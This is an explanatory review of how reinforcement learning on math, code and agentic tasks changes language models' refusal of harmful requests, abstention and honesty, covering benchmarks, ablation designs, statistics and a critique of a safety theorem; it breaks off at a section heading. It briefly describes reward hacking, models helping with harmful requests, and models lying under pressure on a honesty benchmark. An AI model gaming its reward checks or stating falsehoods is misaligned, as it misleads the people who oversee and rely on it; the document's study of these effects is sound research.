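# How math, code and agentic training tasks affect the safety of language models trained by reinforcement learning

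## What are the training domains, and which safety behaviours are measured?

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. A program can score most of the tasks: math problems with known answers, programming problems with tests and, increasingly, long jobs in which the model uses tools. Few of the tasks contain a harmful request or an unanswerable question. But every update changes the same weights that govern how the model handles such prompts, so training on algebra can alter unrelated behaviour.

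### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has had little practice at following instructions or declining them. The later stages of training are easiest to follow in the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and weights from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate about 2.3 million example answers. Next came preference tuning, with 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts in math, code, instruction following (requests with constraints that a program can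 check) and general chat.

The safety examples are almost all in the earlier stages. The SFT data include about 90,000 safety prompts and the preference data about 12,000, while the reinforcement learning mix has no safety category. The model therefore learns to decline harmful requests first, then trains for a long time on tasks where declining usually earns no reward. By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model whose training includes a reinforcement learning stage on human preferences that contains some safety prompts.

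Reinforcement learning can also start directly from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained a set of models this way, called RL-Zero, with separate runs on math, code, instruction following and general chat, and one on a mix. The starting model matters for safety because an instruction-tuned model has learned refusals that further training can remove, and a base model has far fewer of them.

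### The objective and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the form in which an automatic check supplies the score. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write its objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, in this way:

J(π) = E[ f(x, Y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, Y is an answer the model produces for it, and π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The reward f(x, Y) is 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. E takes the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the share of attempts that pass. The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(Y) / π_ref(Y)) over the answers the model now gives. π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually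 the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different, and β sets how large the penalty is per unit of divergence.

Cho and colleagues also derive the optimal solution. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each line of reasoning by exp(g/β), where g is the chance that the line ends in success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A line that always succeeds gains a factor of about 2.7 over one that always fails when β = 1, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. On this account, training changes the probabilities of lines of reasoning the model could already have written, and a small β allows large changes.

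The penalty gives only limited protection. In practice the trainer computes it on answers to the training prompts, so in a math run it keeps the model's math answers close to those of the starting model but does not directly limit how the model replies to harmful requests. Many developers have also dropped the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a coefficient of 0.04, but Ettinger and colleagues removed the term to allow larger updates and report that this did not destabilise training. Yang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero in most stages and kept it at 0.03 for the stage that trained on human preferences.

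Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is the usual way of pursuing this objective. The trainer samples several answers to one prompt (64 in that work), scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every value is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how good an answer is,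 whereas GRPO compares the answer with the others in its group. Some variants change the calculation. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, leave out the division because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.

### One episode in each domain

A training domain is a kind of task together with the check that scores it. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example from competition math. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. Which number was erased? The model reasons, often for thousands of tokens, and puts its final answer in a box. A program compares it with the answer key, which here is 7. The Olmo 3 checker uses a symbolic algebra library to accept equivalent ways of writing an answer, and returns 1 or 0. The reasoning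 isn't scored, so a bad argument that reaches 7 gets the full reward. A response of "I cannot tell" gets 0, the same as a wrong number.

For code training, Yang and colleagues took problems from programming contests and removed every one that another model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved in all eight attempts, which left about 3,500. The model being trained reads a problem, reasons and submits a program, which a server runs against a set of tests instead of comparing it with an answer key. The model earns 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues chose this strict rule to discourage reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Ettinger and colleagues also tried rewarding the percentage of tests passed.

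An environment is the setting of a task (the prompt, any tools and the scoring program). In an agentic environment, the model takes several actions and sees their results before it receives a score. In the software engineering stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, each episode starts with a copy of a code repository and a bug report. The model reads, searches and edits files, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, for up to 200 turns. The scoring program then compiles the patched code and runs its unit tests, and GRPO applies that single score to everything the model wrote during the episode.

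Agentic tasks don't have to involve programming. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on more than 150 kinds of simulated online service. The reward depends on whether the model's calls are valid and their arguments consistent, on the final state of the database, and on an AI judge's assessment of whether the user got what they wanted. The model was also trained on search tasks, with one or more rounds of retrieval before the final answer.

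### What else changes with the domain

Swapping one domain for another changes several things together. Four stages from the training of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* give an idea of the spread:

| Stage | Prompt | Length limit (tokens) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents | Question on an input of up to 32,000 tokens | 49,000 | AI judge |
| Contest code | Hard competition problem | 118,000 | Tests, all or nothing |
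| Code repair without tools | Software fault, with the relevant code supplied | 98,304 | AI judge |
| Software agent | Software fault in a live repository | 256,000, over up to 200 turns | Compilation and unit tests |

Software repair appears twice, scored once by an AI judge and once by real tests, so knowing that a task is "code" is not enough to know what the training rewards. Answer length varies over time as well as between domains. *DeepSeekMath* capped its math answers at 1,024 tokens in 2024, while the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 across their training mix.

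Current training mixtures are also far broader than math and code. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports training one model on 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks, including quantitative finance, scientific research and rebuilding popular open-source programs in other languages. The sampling rates changed during training to favour whatever the model was learning from most at the time. Researchers could not isolate the effect of a single domain from such a run.

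### How researchers score the four outcomes

**Refusal and harmful compliance.** Refusal here means declining a request because it is harmful, and harmful compliance means giving real help with it. Researchers measure both by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and having another model, the judge, label the responses. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labelled as harmful help. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used requests from two public collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The judge labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a model can give dangerous details in its reasoning and then decline in its answer. Cho and colleagues used two classifiers built for the task, one that rates a conversation's harmfulness from 0 to 4 and one, from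 the HarmBench project, that gives a yes or no. Latif and colleagues caution that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. An unsafe rate of 10% in one study and 15% in another may describe the same behaviour.

A model can have a low unsafe rate because it produces nonsense or no answer at all, rather than because it refuses. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7% (140 of 1,200) and made the model look safer because it failed to finish. This matters for reasoning models because they can use up their token limit before they reach an answer. A model that refuses everything would also have an unsafe rate of zero, so a separate test on harmless requests is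 needed.

**Abstention** means saying that a question cannot be answered or that one does not know the answer. For example, if the words "beginning with 1" are removed from the blackboard problem, many different sets of numbers fit, and the right response is to point that out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing context, unclear intent, or events too recent for the model to know about. It counts any response that avoids a direct answer as abstention, including one that voices uncertainty or answers only part of the question. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges the responses, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample labelled by hand. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of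 abstentions that were called for, is used to detect models that abstain on everything. Shi and colleagues use a narrower test. Each prompt asks the model to reply "I don't know" if it does not know the answer, and a program looks for exactly those words in the box, so a response that explains why the problem is unsolvable but still boxes a number fails.

Shi and colleagues call this behaviour "refusal", so their statement that training can cut refusal rates by more than 80% means that models began to answer impossible questions. The figure does not measure responses to harmful requests. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish abstention from refusals made for reasons of policy, safety or copyright. The distinction matters because a model could easily lose one behaviour and keep the other. From here on, "refusal" means only declining harmful requests, whatever word a source uses.

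A model is **honest** when what it states matches what it believes, and accurate when what it believes is true, so a sincere mistake is still honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy, using 1,500 examples that each concern a checkable fact. The researchers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement. They also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no, and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. An AI judge identifies which version of the fact each response commits to, and a program counts the first response as a lie if it conflicts with the belief. On 150 examples, the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

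Separating honesty from accuracy is useful here because reasoning training may well improve a model's factual knowledge or its use of that knowledge, and an ordinary truthfulness test would count that gain as honesty. But the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive responses do not count as lies, so training that makes a model vaguer can raise its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%, yet no model in the comparison was openly honest on more than 46%. At least a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses therefore counted towards its score without being openly honest.

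### The domain, or the training itself?

Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning on math, with no KL penalty and no safety examples, and then refuses fewer harmful requests. Math may be responsible, because every problem had an answer and the model was rewarded only for giving it. But training on any task might have had the same effect, because the weights kept changing with nothing to preserve refusal. If math is the cause, a developer can change the mix of tasks, but a fault in the method would affect every domain. It therefore matters whether each change in refusal, abstention or honesty comes from the domain or from reinforcement learning in general.

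## How must runs be compared before a change can be credited to a domain?

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each ablation should change one mechanism and keep the environment, random seeds, evaluation and tuning budget fixed. This rule is hard to apply to training domains, because the environment is the part being studied, and changing it changes several other things too.

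Comparisons between finished models from different developers give even weaker evidence. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with the models they started from. Three of them started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained only on math. On tasks other than math, DeepScaleR gained 1.67 points, STILL-3 lost 1.33 and Open-RS3 lost 0.34. Since the domain and the starting model were the same, these differences must come from the data, the settings or chance. A three-point gap between a released math model and a released code model would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of math or code training.

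### Four designs

Let Y(m, c, a) be an outcome such as the unsafe rate, where m, c and a are 1 if the training included math, code or agentic tasks and 0 if it did not. Y(0, 0, 0) is the outcome for the starting model, which has had no reinforcement learning in this experiment.

A single-domain run provides the add-one effect. For math it is

Y(1, 0, 0) − Y(0, 0, 0)

A leave-one-out run provides the effect of removing a domain from the full mixture:

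Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(0, 1, 1)

The add-one effect is the difference between a model trained on one domain with reinforcement learning and the same model before that training, so it includes any effects reinforcement learning has regardless of the task. In the leave-one-out comparison, much of this shared effect cancels because both models have gone through reinforcement learning, but the result depends on the other domains in the mixture. If code already weakens refusal, for example, removing math may change refusal little, even if math would weaken it on its own.

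A leave-out comparison can also miss an effect that its tests don't measure. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes two runs from Qwen3-8B-Base, one with general tasks in the mixture and one without. Their scores on reasoning tests were similar, but the run without general tasks did 13.3% worse on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers.

Developers also train on domains in sequence, for example math and then code. Y(1, 1, 0) doesn't specify the order, so researchers need to train in both orders to separate the effect of code from the effect of coming last. Testing the model between stages helps, but the change during the code stage still depends on how the math stage changed the model.

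A full factorial design covers every combination of domains. Three domains give eight combinations, one of which is the starting model, so the design takes seven runs. Four domains would take fifteen. With three domains, researchers can compute the effect of adding math to each of the four combinations of code and agentic tasks (neither, either one, or both), as well as the average effect. Such designs are expensive and therefore rare. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, for instance, include only single-domain runs and one mix.

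### An invented example

In an invented example, a starting model helps with 20% of harmful requests. The rate is 26% after training on math, 25% after training on code, and 27% after training on both. No run includes agentic tasks.

Adding math to the starting model raises harmful compliance by 6 points, but removing math from the pair lowers it by only 2 (27 − 25). For code the two figures are 5 and 1. If the single-domain effects simply added up, the pair would be at 31%. The difference between the actual and the expected rate is the interaction:

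27 − 26 − 25 + 20 = −4

One explanation is that reinforcement learning on any task adds s points once, while math adds a further m points and code a further c. Here m and c are effect sizes, not the zeros and ones used above. Then s + m = 6, s + c = 5 and s + m + c = 7, which gives s = 4, m = 2 and c = 1. Four of the six points that seemed to come from math would also have come from reinforcement learning on code, but a team that trained only the math model could not have detected this.

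This fit is not evidence for the explanation, because three equations like these in three unknowns always have a solution. Runs with agentic tasks would test the explanation. Suppose agentic tasks alone bring the rate to 27%, so that their own effect is 3 points. If the shared effect is 4 points, the rate should then be 29% for math with agentic tasks, 28% for code with agentic tasks and 30% for all three.

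Two other explanations fit the original four numbers. Math and code may weaken refusal in different ways but affect the same borderline requests, each of which can change from refusal to compliance only once. Alternatively, the mixed run may have had the same total number of updates as each single-domain run, with half from each domain. If effects are proportional to the number of updates, the mixed run would then be expected to reach 25.5%, and the shortfall from 31% would not require a shared effect. A report of a mixed run therefore has to include whether the second domain added updates or replaced some of the first domain's.

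A control run with a random reward comes closer to isolating the effect of the updates themselves. *VeriLogic* (2026) reports one for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on logic problems. Accuracy was 90.00% before reinforcement learning, 92.70% after training with the real reward and 91.94% after training with a random one. So 1.94 of the 2.70 points gained appeared without any information about which answers were right. However, a random-reward run doesn't capture everything that domains share. Math and code training both reward the model for giving an answer, which a random reward does not, so finding the effect of that shared incentive requires a second real domain.

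### Math, code and puzzles in every combination

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a nearly full factorial experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on math, code and logic puzzles, separately and in every combination. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three math tests, two code tests and two puzzle tests.

| Trained on | Math | Code | Puzzles |
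|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 |
| Math | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 |
| Code | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 |
| Math, code | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 |
| Math, puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 |
| Code, puzzles | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 |
| All three | 49.75 | about 73.6 | 49.73 |

The effect of math training on the code score depended on which other domains the model was trained on. It was −3.2 points when math was the only domain, +1.1 alongside code, −26.5 alongside puzzles and −1.2 alongside both. The average, −7.5, is not close to any of the four. Code training alone also lowered the math score, by 3.3 points, so the single-domain runs suggest that math and code interfere. Yet the model trained on both did about as well on math as the math-only model and slightly better on code than the code-only model.

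The puzzle scores of the runs without puzzle training follow the same pattern as the invented example. Math raised the score by 13.4 points, code by 13.5 and the two together by only 16.3, so removing either one from the pair would lower the score by less than 3 points. The same equations give a shared effect of about 10.6 points. Much of this shared effect may have little to do with logic. In both single-domain runs, most of the rise was on one of the two puzzle tests, where the starting model scored 0.27%, so reinforcement learning on any task may have taught the model to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

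In these experiments, half of the math data were competition-style problems and half came from CountDown, a game in which the player must reach a target using every given number exactly once. The code score was 60.60 after training on the competition problems alone, fell to 29.59 after CountDown alone, and was 64.23 after both. Because the two kinds of math data affected code scores so differently, a safety result from one math dataset may not hold for another.

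Hu and colleagues trained three single-domain runs with more uniform settings. All three started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and used GRPO with the same batch size, learning rate and length limit. Each made one pass through 40,000 problems in math, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning (law, finance, medicine and similar subjects). The math run gained 3.13 points on math and 1.7 on code but lost 1.93 on knowledge tasks. The code run gained 4.21 on code, barely changed on math (−0.15) and lost 3.98 on knowledge tasks. The knowledge run gained 1.17 on math but lost 3.10 on knowledge tasks.

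They also trained a mixed model on 13,333 problems from each domain, which kept the total about the same. Its math score fell by 3.62 points, although no single-domain run had lost more than 0.15. As in Li and colleagues' study, the single-domain effects did not predict the mixture's effects well. Neither team measured refusal, but there is no obvious reason why single-domain runs should predict safety effects any better.

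*To Mix or To Merge* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports further signs of a shared effect. One fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model was trained separately on math, coding, science and instruction following. All four runs raised its score on the AIME 2024 math competition, from 54.9% to between 60.8% and 71.5%, and instruction following helped more than coding did. Each run noticeably changed roughly 30% of the weights. For any two domains, the weights changed in both runs made up 43–49% of those changed in either, against 18% expected by chance. Training on different domains thus tends to change many of the same weights, though the directions of the changes were only modestly similar.

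### What changes along with the domain

Researchers can train every run for the same number of updates, but it is better to test each run at several points and compare the curves. In Hu and colleagues' math run, the gap between gains on math and results elsewhere widened during training, then levelled off after about one pass through the data. So a math run stopped late and a code run stopped early would differ for reasons unrelated to the domain. Wang and colleagues trained their mixed run for 400 updates and their single-domain runs for 200 each, so comparing the final models doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

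**Difficulty and useful signal.** If the model passes with probability p and gives n independent answers, the chance that a prompt is useful to GRPO, with answers neither all right nor all wrong, is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When a model's answers to a problem are scored against each other, the group provides a reward signal only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. If the model gives eight answers, each with probability p of being correct, the chance of such a mixed group is 99% at p = 0.5, but 34% at p = 0.95 and 15% at p = 0.02. Two runs with equal numbers of updates can therefore receive very different amounts of training signal. Researchers can choose problems on which the starting model has similar pass rates in each domain, and record the share of mixed groups as training continues. Li and colleagues found that training collapsed on a hard puzzle set when only a fully correct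 solution earned a reward, because the model almost never produced one.

The accuracy of the reward check also matters. Hu and colleagues inspected 100 training examples by hand and judged the rewards correct 94% of the time in math, 99% in code and 97% in knowledge tasks. The three runs used the same settings but learned different amounts on their training tasks. Over 625 updates each, the average reward rose by 9.7% in the math run, 21.7% in the code run and 71.0% in the knowledge run.

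Answers vary in length, so runs with the same number of updates can generate different numbers of tokens, and vice versa. A careful study would report both. Two hundred updates took Wang and colleagues 3,187 GPU-hours for coding and 378 for instruction following, because the tasks differed in response length and in the compute needed for scoring. Li and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in any run that included math and 4,096 in the others, and they also changed the batch size and the number of answers per prompt, so their cleanest comparisons are between mixtures that all contain math.

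A prompt template is the fixed text around a question, which may ask the model to reason inside certain tags. Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on logic puzzles with one template and then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. It scored 73.2% with the training template and 1.8% with the template normally used for that family of models. If a math run and a code run use different templates, a safety test that uses one run's template puts the model from the other run at a disadvantage. Researchers should test all models, including the starting model, on the same harmful requests in the same set of templates.

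Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured how far training moved models from their starting point. They computed the KL divergence between the old and new models' token probabilities, checked how highly the old model would have ranked each token the new one wrote, and tracked shifts in internal activations. Training one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same math questions shifted its activations on math prompts by 8.5 with reinforcement learning and by 19–21 with the two versions of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, went from 69.2% to 70.0% with reinforcement learning but fell to about 42% with SFT. The same domain can therefore have very different side effects under different training methods.

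For a safety study, researchers would need to measure distance on harmful requests as well as on math problems. They should be careful about comparing only runs at equal distance, because if math weakens refusal by moving the model further, that comparison removes part of the effect. Distance is also an unreliable substitute for the outcome. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between KL divergence and changes in performance when they combined domains.

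### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

The type of reward usually changes with the domain. For open-ended conversation, developers generally use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, instead of an automatic check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. Each main run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts for 60 iterations, using PPO with no KL penalty. The prompts were competition math problems, web questions (mostly in science and engineering) or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

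| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The last column is the percentage of 805 instructions on which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Math and code scores were similar in all five runs, while these win rates ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. But the runs with the lowest and highest win rates differ in both training prompts and reward. Replacing only the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points when training on math prompts and 12.7 when training on web prompts. With the reward model in both runs, replacing math prompts with chat prompts added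 26.9 points.

Yin and colleagues have no run that uses a verifier on chat prompts, which lack reference answers, so the effect of the reward on those prompts is unknown. Every run also gained at least 25.6 points over the starting model, which again suggests a large effect common to all the training.

The sizes of the effects depended on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the three re-tested runs stayed in the same order, but the run on chat prompts with the reward model led the run on math prompts with the verifier by only 13.0 points, down from 31.3.

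The result also depended on when the models were tested. After one pass through the math prompts, the model trained with the verifier scored 7.3% on HumanEval and the one trained with the reward model scored 73.2%. After five passes, they scored 81.1% and 79.3%. Yin and colleagues attribute the early gap to how quickly each run learned the response format. Testing only the first checkpoint would have suggested that the reward had a very large effect on coding.

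The win rate also differed with training order, although both orders used the same data and the same number of updates. Training on verified web questions and then on chat gave a win rate of 50.1, and the opposite order gave 60.4. With math in place of web questions, the figures were 48.8 and 52.2.

Training on math problems scored by a verifier could easily affect refusal differently from training on chat scored by a reward model. The reward model may have learned from human preferences to give harmful answers lower scores, in which case the difference would be due to the reward rather than the domain. Yin and colleagues did not test this.

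### Seeds, paired tests and equivalence

A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different models, and the size of the difference depends on what is measured. For reinforcement learning on code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations across three seeds of under 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7–1.0 for 7-billion-parameter models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds of one fine-tuning recipe, more than any change of data or recipe produced, although all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended. Stable math scores therefore don't guarantee stable refusal rates, so researchers need to run the safety test on models trained with different seeds.

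According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, a single seed cannot support a claim of a two-point accuracy gain. Two seeds are not much better, since *CRAX* (2026) reports that on a set of simulated control tasks the margin of error was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their configurations, with a second seed.

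Pairing runs by seed can greatly reduce the uncertainty in a comparison. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two robot-control models, each trained with the same five seeds. The standard deviations of their success rates across seeds were 1.2 and 1.5 points, about as large as the average difference of 1.1 points between the models. But one model scored higher with every seed, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points when the runs are paired by seed, compared with about 0.9 when all ten are treated as unrelated.

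Safety results can also be paired by request, because every model answers the same ones. Suppose the invented rates of 20% and 26% came from 500 requests. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference would run from about 0.8 to 11.2. Now suppose the math-trained model complied with 40 requests that the starting model had refused, and refused 10 that the starting model had answered. The difference is still 6 points, but a paired calculation, which uses only the 50 changed responses, narrows the interval to about 3.3 to 8.7. Hu and colleagues' significance test groups results by benchmark but doesn't pair them by question, so it is less precise than it could be.

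Interactions are harder to estimate than single effects because they combine the errors of four rates. With 500 requests and no pairing, the shared effect of 4 points in the invented example would have an interval from about −3.5 to 11.5. This interval includes zero, so the pattern that seemed to separate math from reinforcement learning in general could be noise.

A non-significant difference does not show that two runs are equivalent. In the invented pair, removing math lowered harmful compliance by 2 points, with an unpaired interval from about −3.4 to 7.4. That interval includes zero, but also 6, the full effect of math on its own. To show equivalence, researchers must choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual method, two one-sided tests, requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside that margin. With a margin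 of 2 points and rates near 26%, this would take about 2,600 requests per run even if the observed difference were zero, and more to allow for variation between seeds.

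## Does training on math or code weaken refusal of harmful requests?

Cho and colleagues conclude that training on math or code does not weaken refusal if it is done by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They support this with a mathematical argument and with tests of six trained models, including one trained on code. Their published results justify a weaker conclusion. The average unsafe rate fell only because of two models that answered most harmful requests before training. In the other four, the rate rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written reasoning raised the unsafe rate by much more.

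### The argument that refusal survives

Cho and colleagues describe the model as randomly picking a line of reasoning, r, and then randomly generating an answer that follows it. They assume that, for a given prompt, each line of reasoning has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of a safe answer, s(r). The model's safety on the prompt is then the average of s(r), weighted by how likely the model is to pick each line.

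The model that maximises the RLVR objective, as explained earlier, multiplies the original probability of each line by a weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and rescales:

p\*(r) = p_ref(r) · w(r) / E[w]

Here E is an average over the lines of the reference model. The safety of the trained model is therefore E[s·w] / E[w]. By the definition of covariance, E[s·w] = E[s]·E[w] + Cov(s, w). Dividing by E[w] and subtracting the original safety, E[s], leaves

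change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

E[w] is always positive, so the covariance determines the direction of the change. Training makes the model safer if the lines that succeed at the task are also the safer ones, and weakens refusal if they are the less safe ones. Cho and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality for the change, including its sign.

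Suppose a model uses two lines of reasoning equally often. One is cautious and questions what it has been asked, while the other is persistent and keeps going until it has an answer. With β = 0.1, the numbers might be:

| | Cautious line | Persistent line | Average before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe answer, s | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Chance of success, g | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Weight, exp(g/β) | 54.6 | 403.4 | 229.0 |
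| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Probability after training | 0.12 | 0.88 | |

Safety falls from 0.80 to 0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.7, or about 0.72, while the success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The formula gives the same change in safety, since the covariance is −17.4 and −17.4 / 229.0 is about −0.08. Swapping the success rates, so that caution is rewarded, raises safety to about 0.88.

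The training domain affects refusal through this covariance. The starting model determines how safe each line is, but the line's chance of success depends on the task. In this example, a domain that rewards persistence would weaken refusal, and one that rewards questioning the premises would strengthen it.

If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all, whatever the value of β. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward can achieve this by paying nothing outside the target task. For cases where independence fails, they derive a worst-case limit. Let ρ(r) be the ratio of a line's new probability to its old one. The change in safety equals E[(ρ − 1)·s], and because s never exceeds 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

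|change in safety| ≤ √E[(ρ − 1)²]

The quantity under the root is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example, the limit is 0.76, about ten times the actual change of 0.08.

The limit is even looser at the settings used in practice. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, following the recipe in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025). At β = 0.0001, if one line succeeds one percentage point more often than another, full optimisation multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The model would then use the most successful line almost every time. In the two-line example, safety would fall to 0.70 and the limit would be 1.00, which rules out nothing because safety can only vary between 0 and 1. Real runs stop long before this optimum. If models still refuse harmful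 requests after these runs, the weak penalty in the theorem is probably not the reason.

### Harmful prompts are not in the training set

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem applies only to prompts in the training set. In these runs, those were math or code problems, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty covers anything else. Two models that give identical answers to these problems would have the same value under the training objective, even if one refused every harmful request and the other helped with all of them. The optimum therefore doesn't determine how the model responds to harmful requests.

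The argument would work if the training set included harmful prompts that always earned zero reward. All responses to those prompts would then earn the same reward, and the KL penalty would favour the model's original responses. Without such prompts, the effect on refusal depends on how the weight changes from math training alter the model's responses to harmful requests. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to KL penalties in general.

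Reinforcement learning may change the model too little to weaken refusal much. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, using GRPO with no KL penalty, and compared it with SFT on the same prompts. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under SFT. Across both methods, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much performance on other tasks fell. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in that drop in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

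Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it already had some chance of writing, whereas SFT can train it on text it would never have produced. When they used SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was the same as with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm.

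This is a more plausible explanation for intact refusal than the theorem, but the evidence for it also has gaps. None of the six benchmarks tests refusal. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with GRPO than with SFT, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In the matched math runs of Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning shifted internal activations on math prompts less than half as much as SFT did. On prompts that need little reasoning, which are closer to a typical harmful request, the shifts were similar, at 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for SFT on long reasoning. So a model can stay close to its starting point on the training task and still change considerably on other prompts.

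### Six trained models and 1,418 harmful prompts

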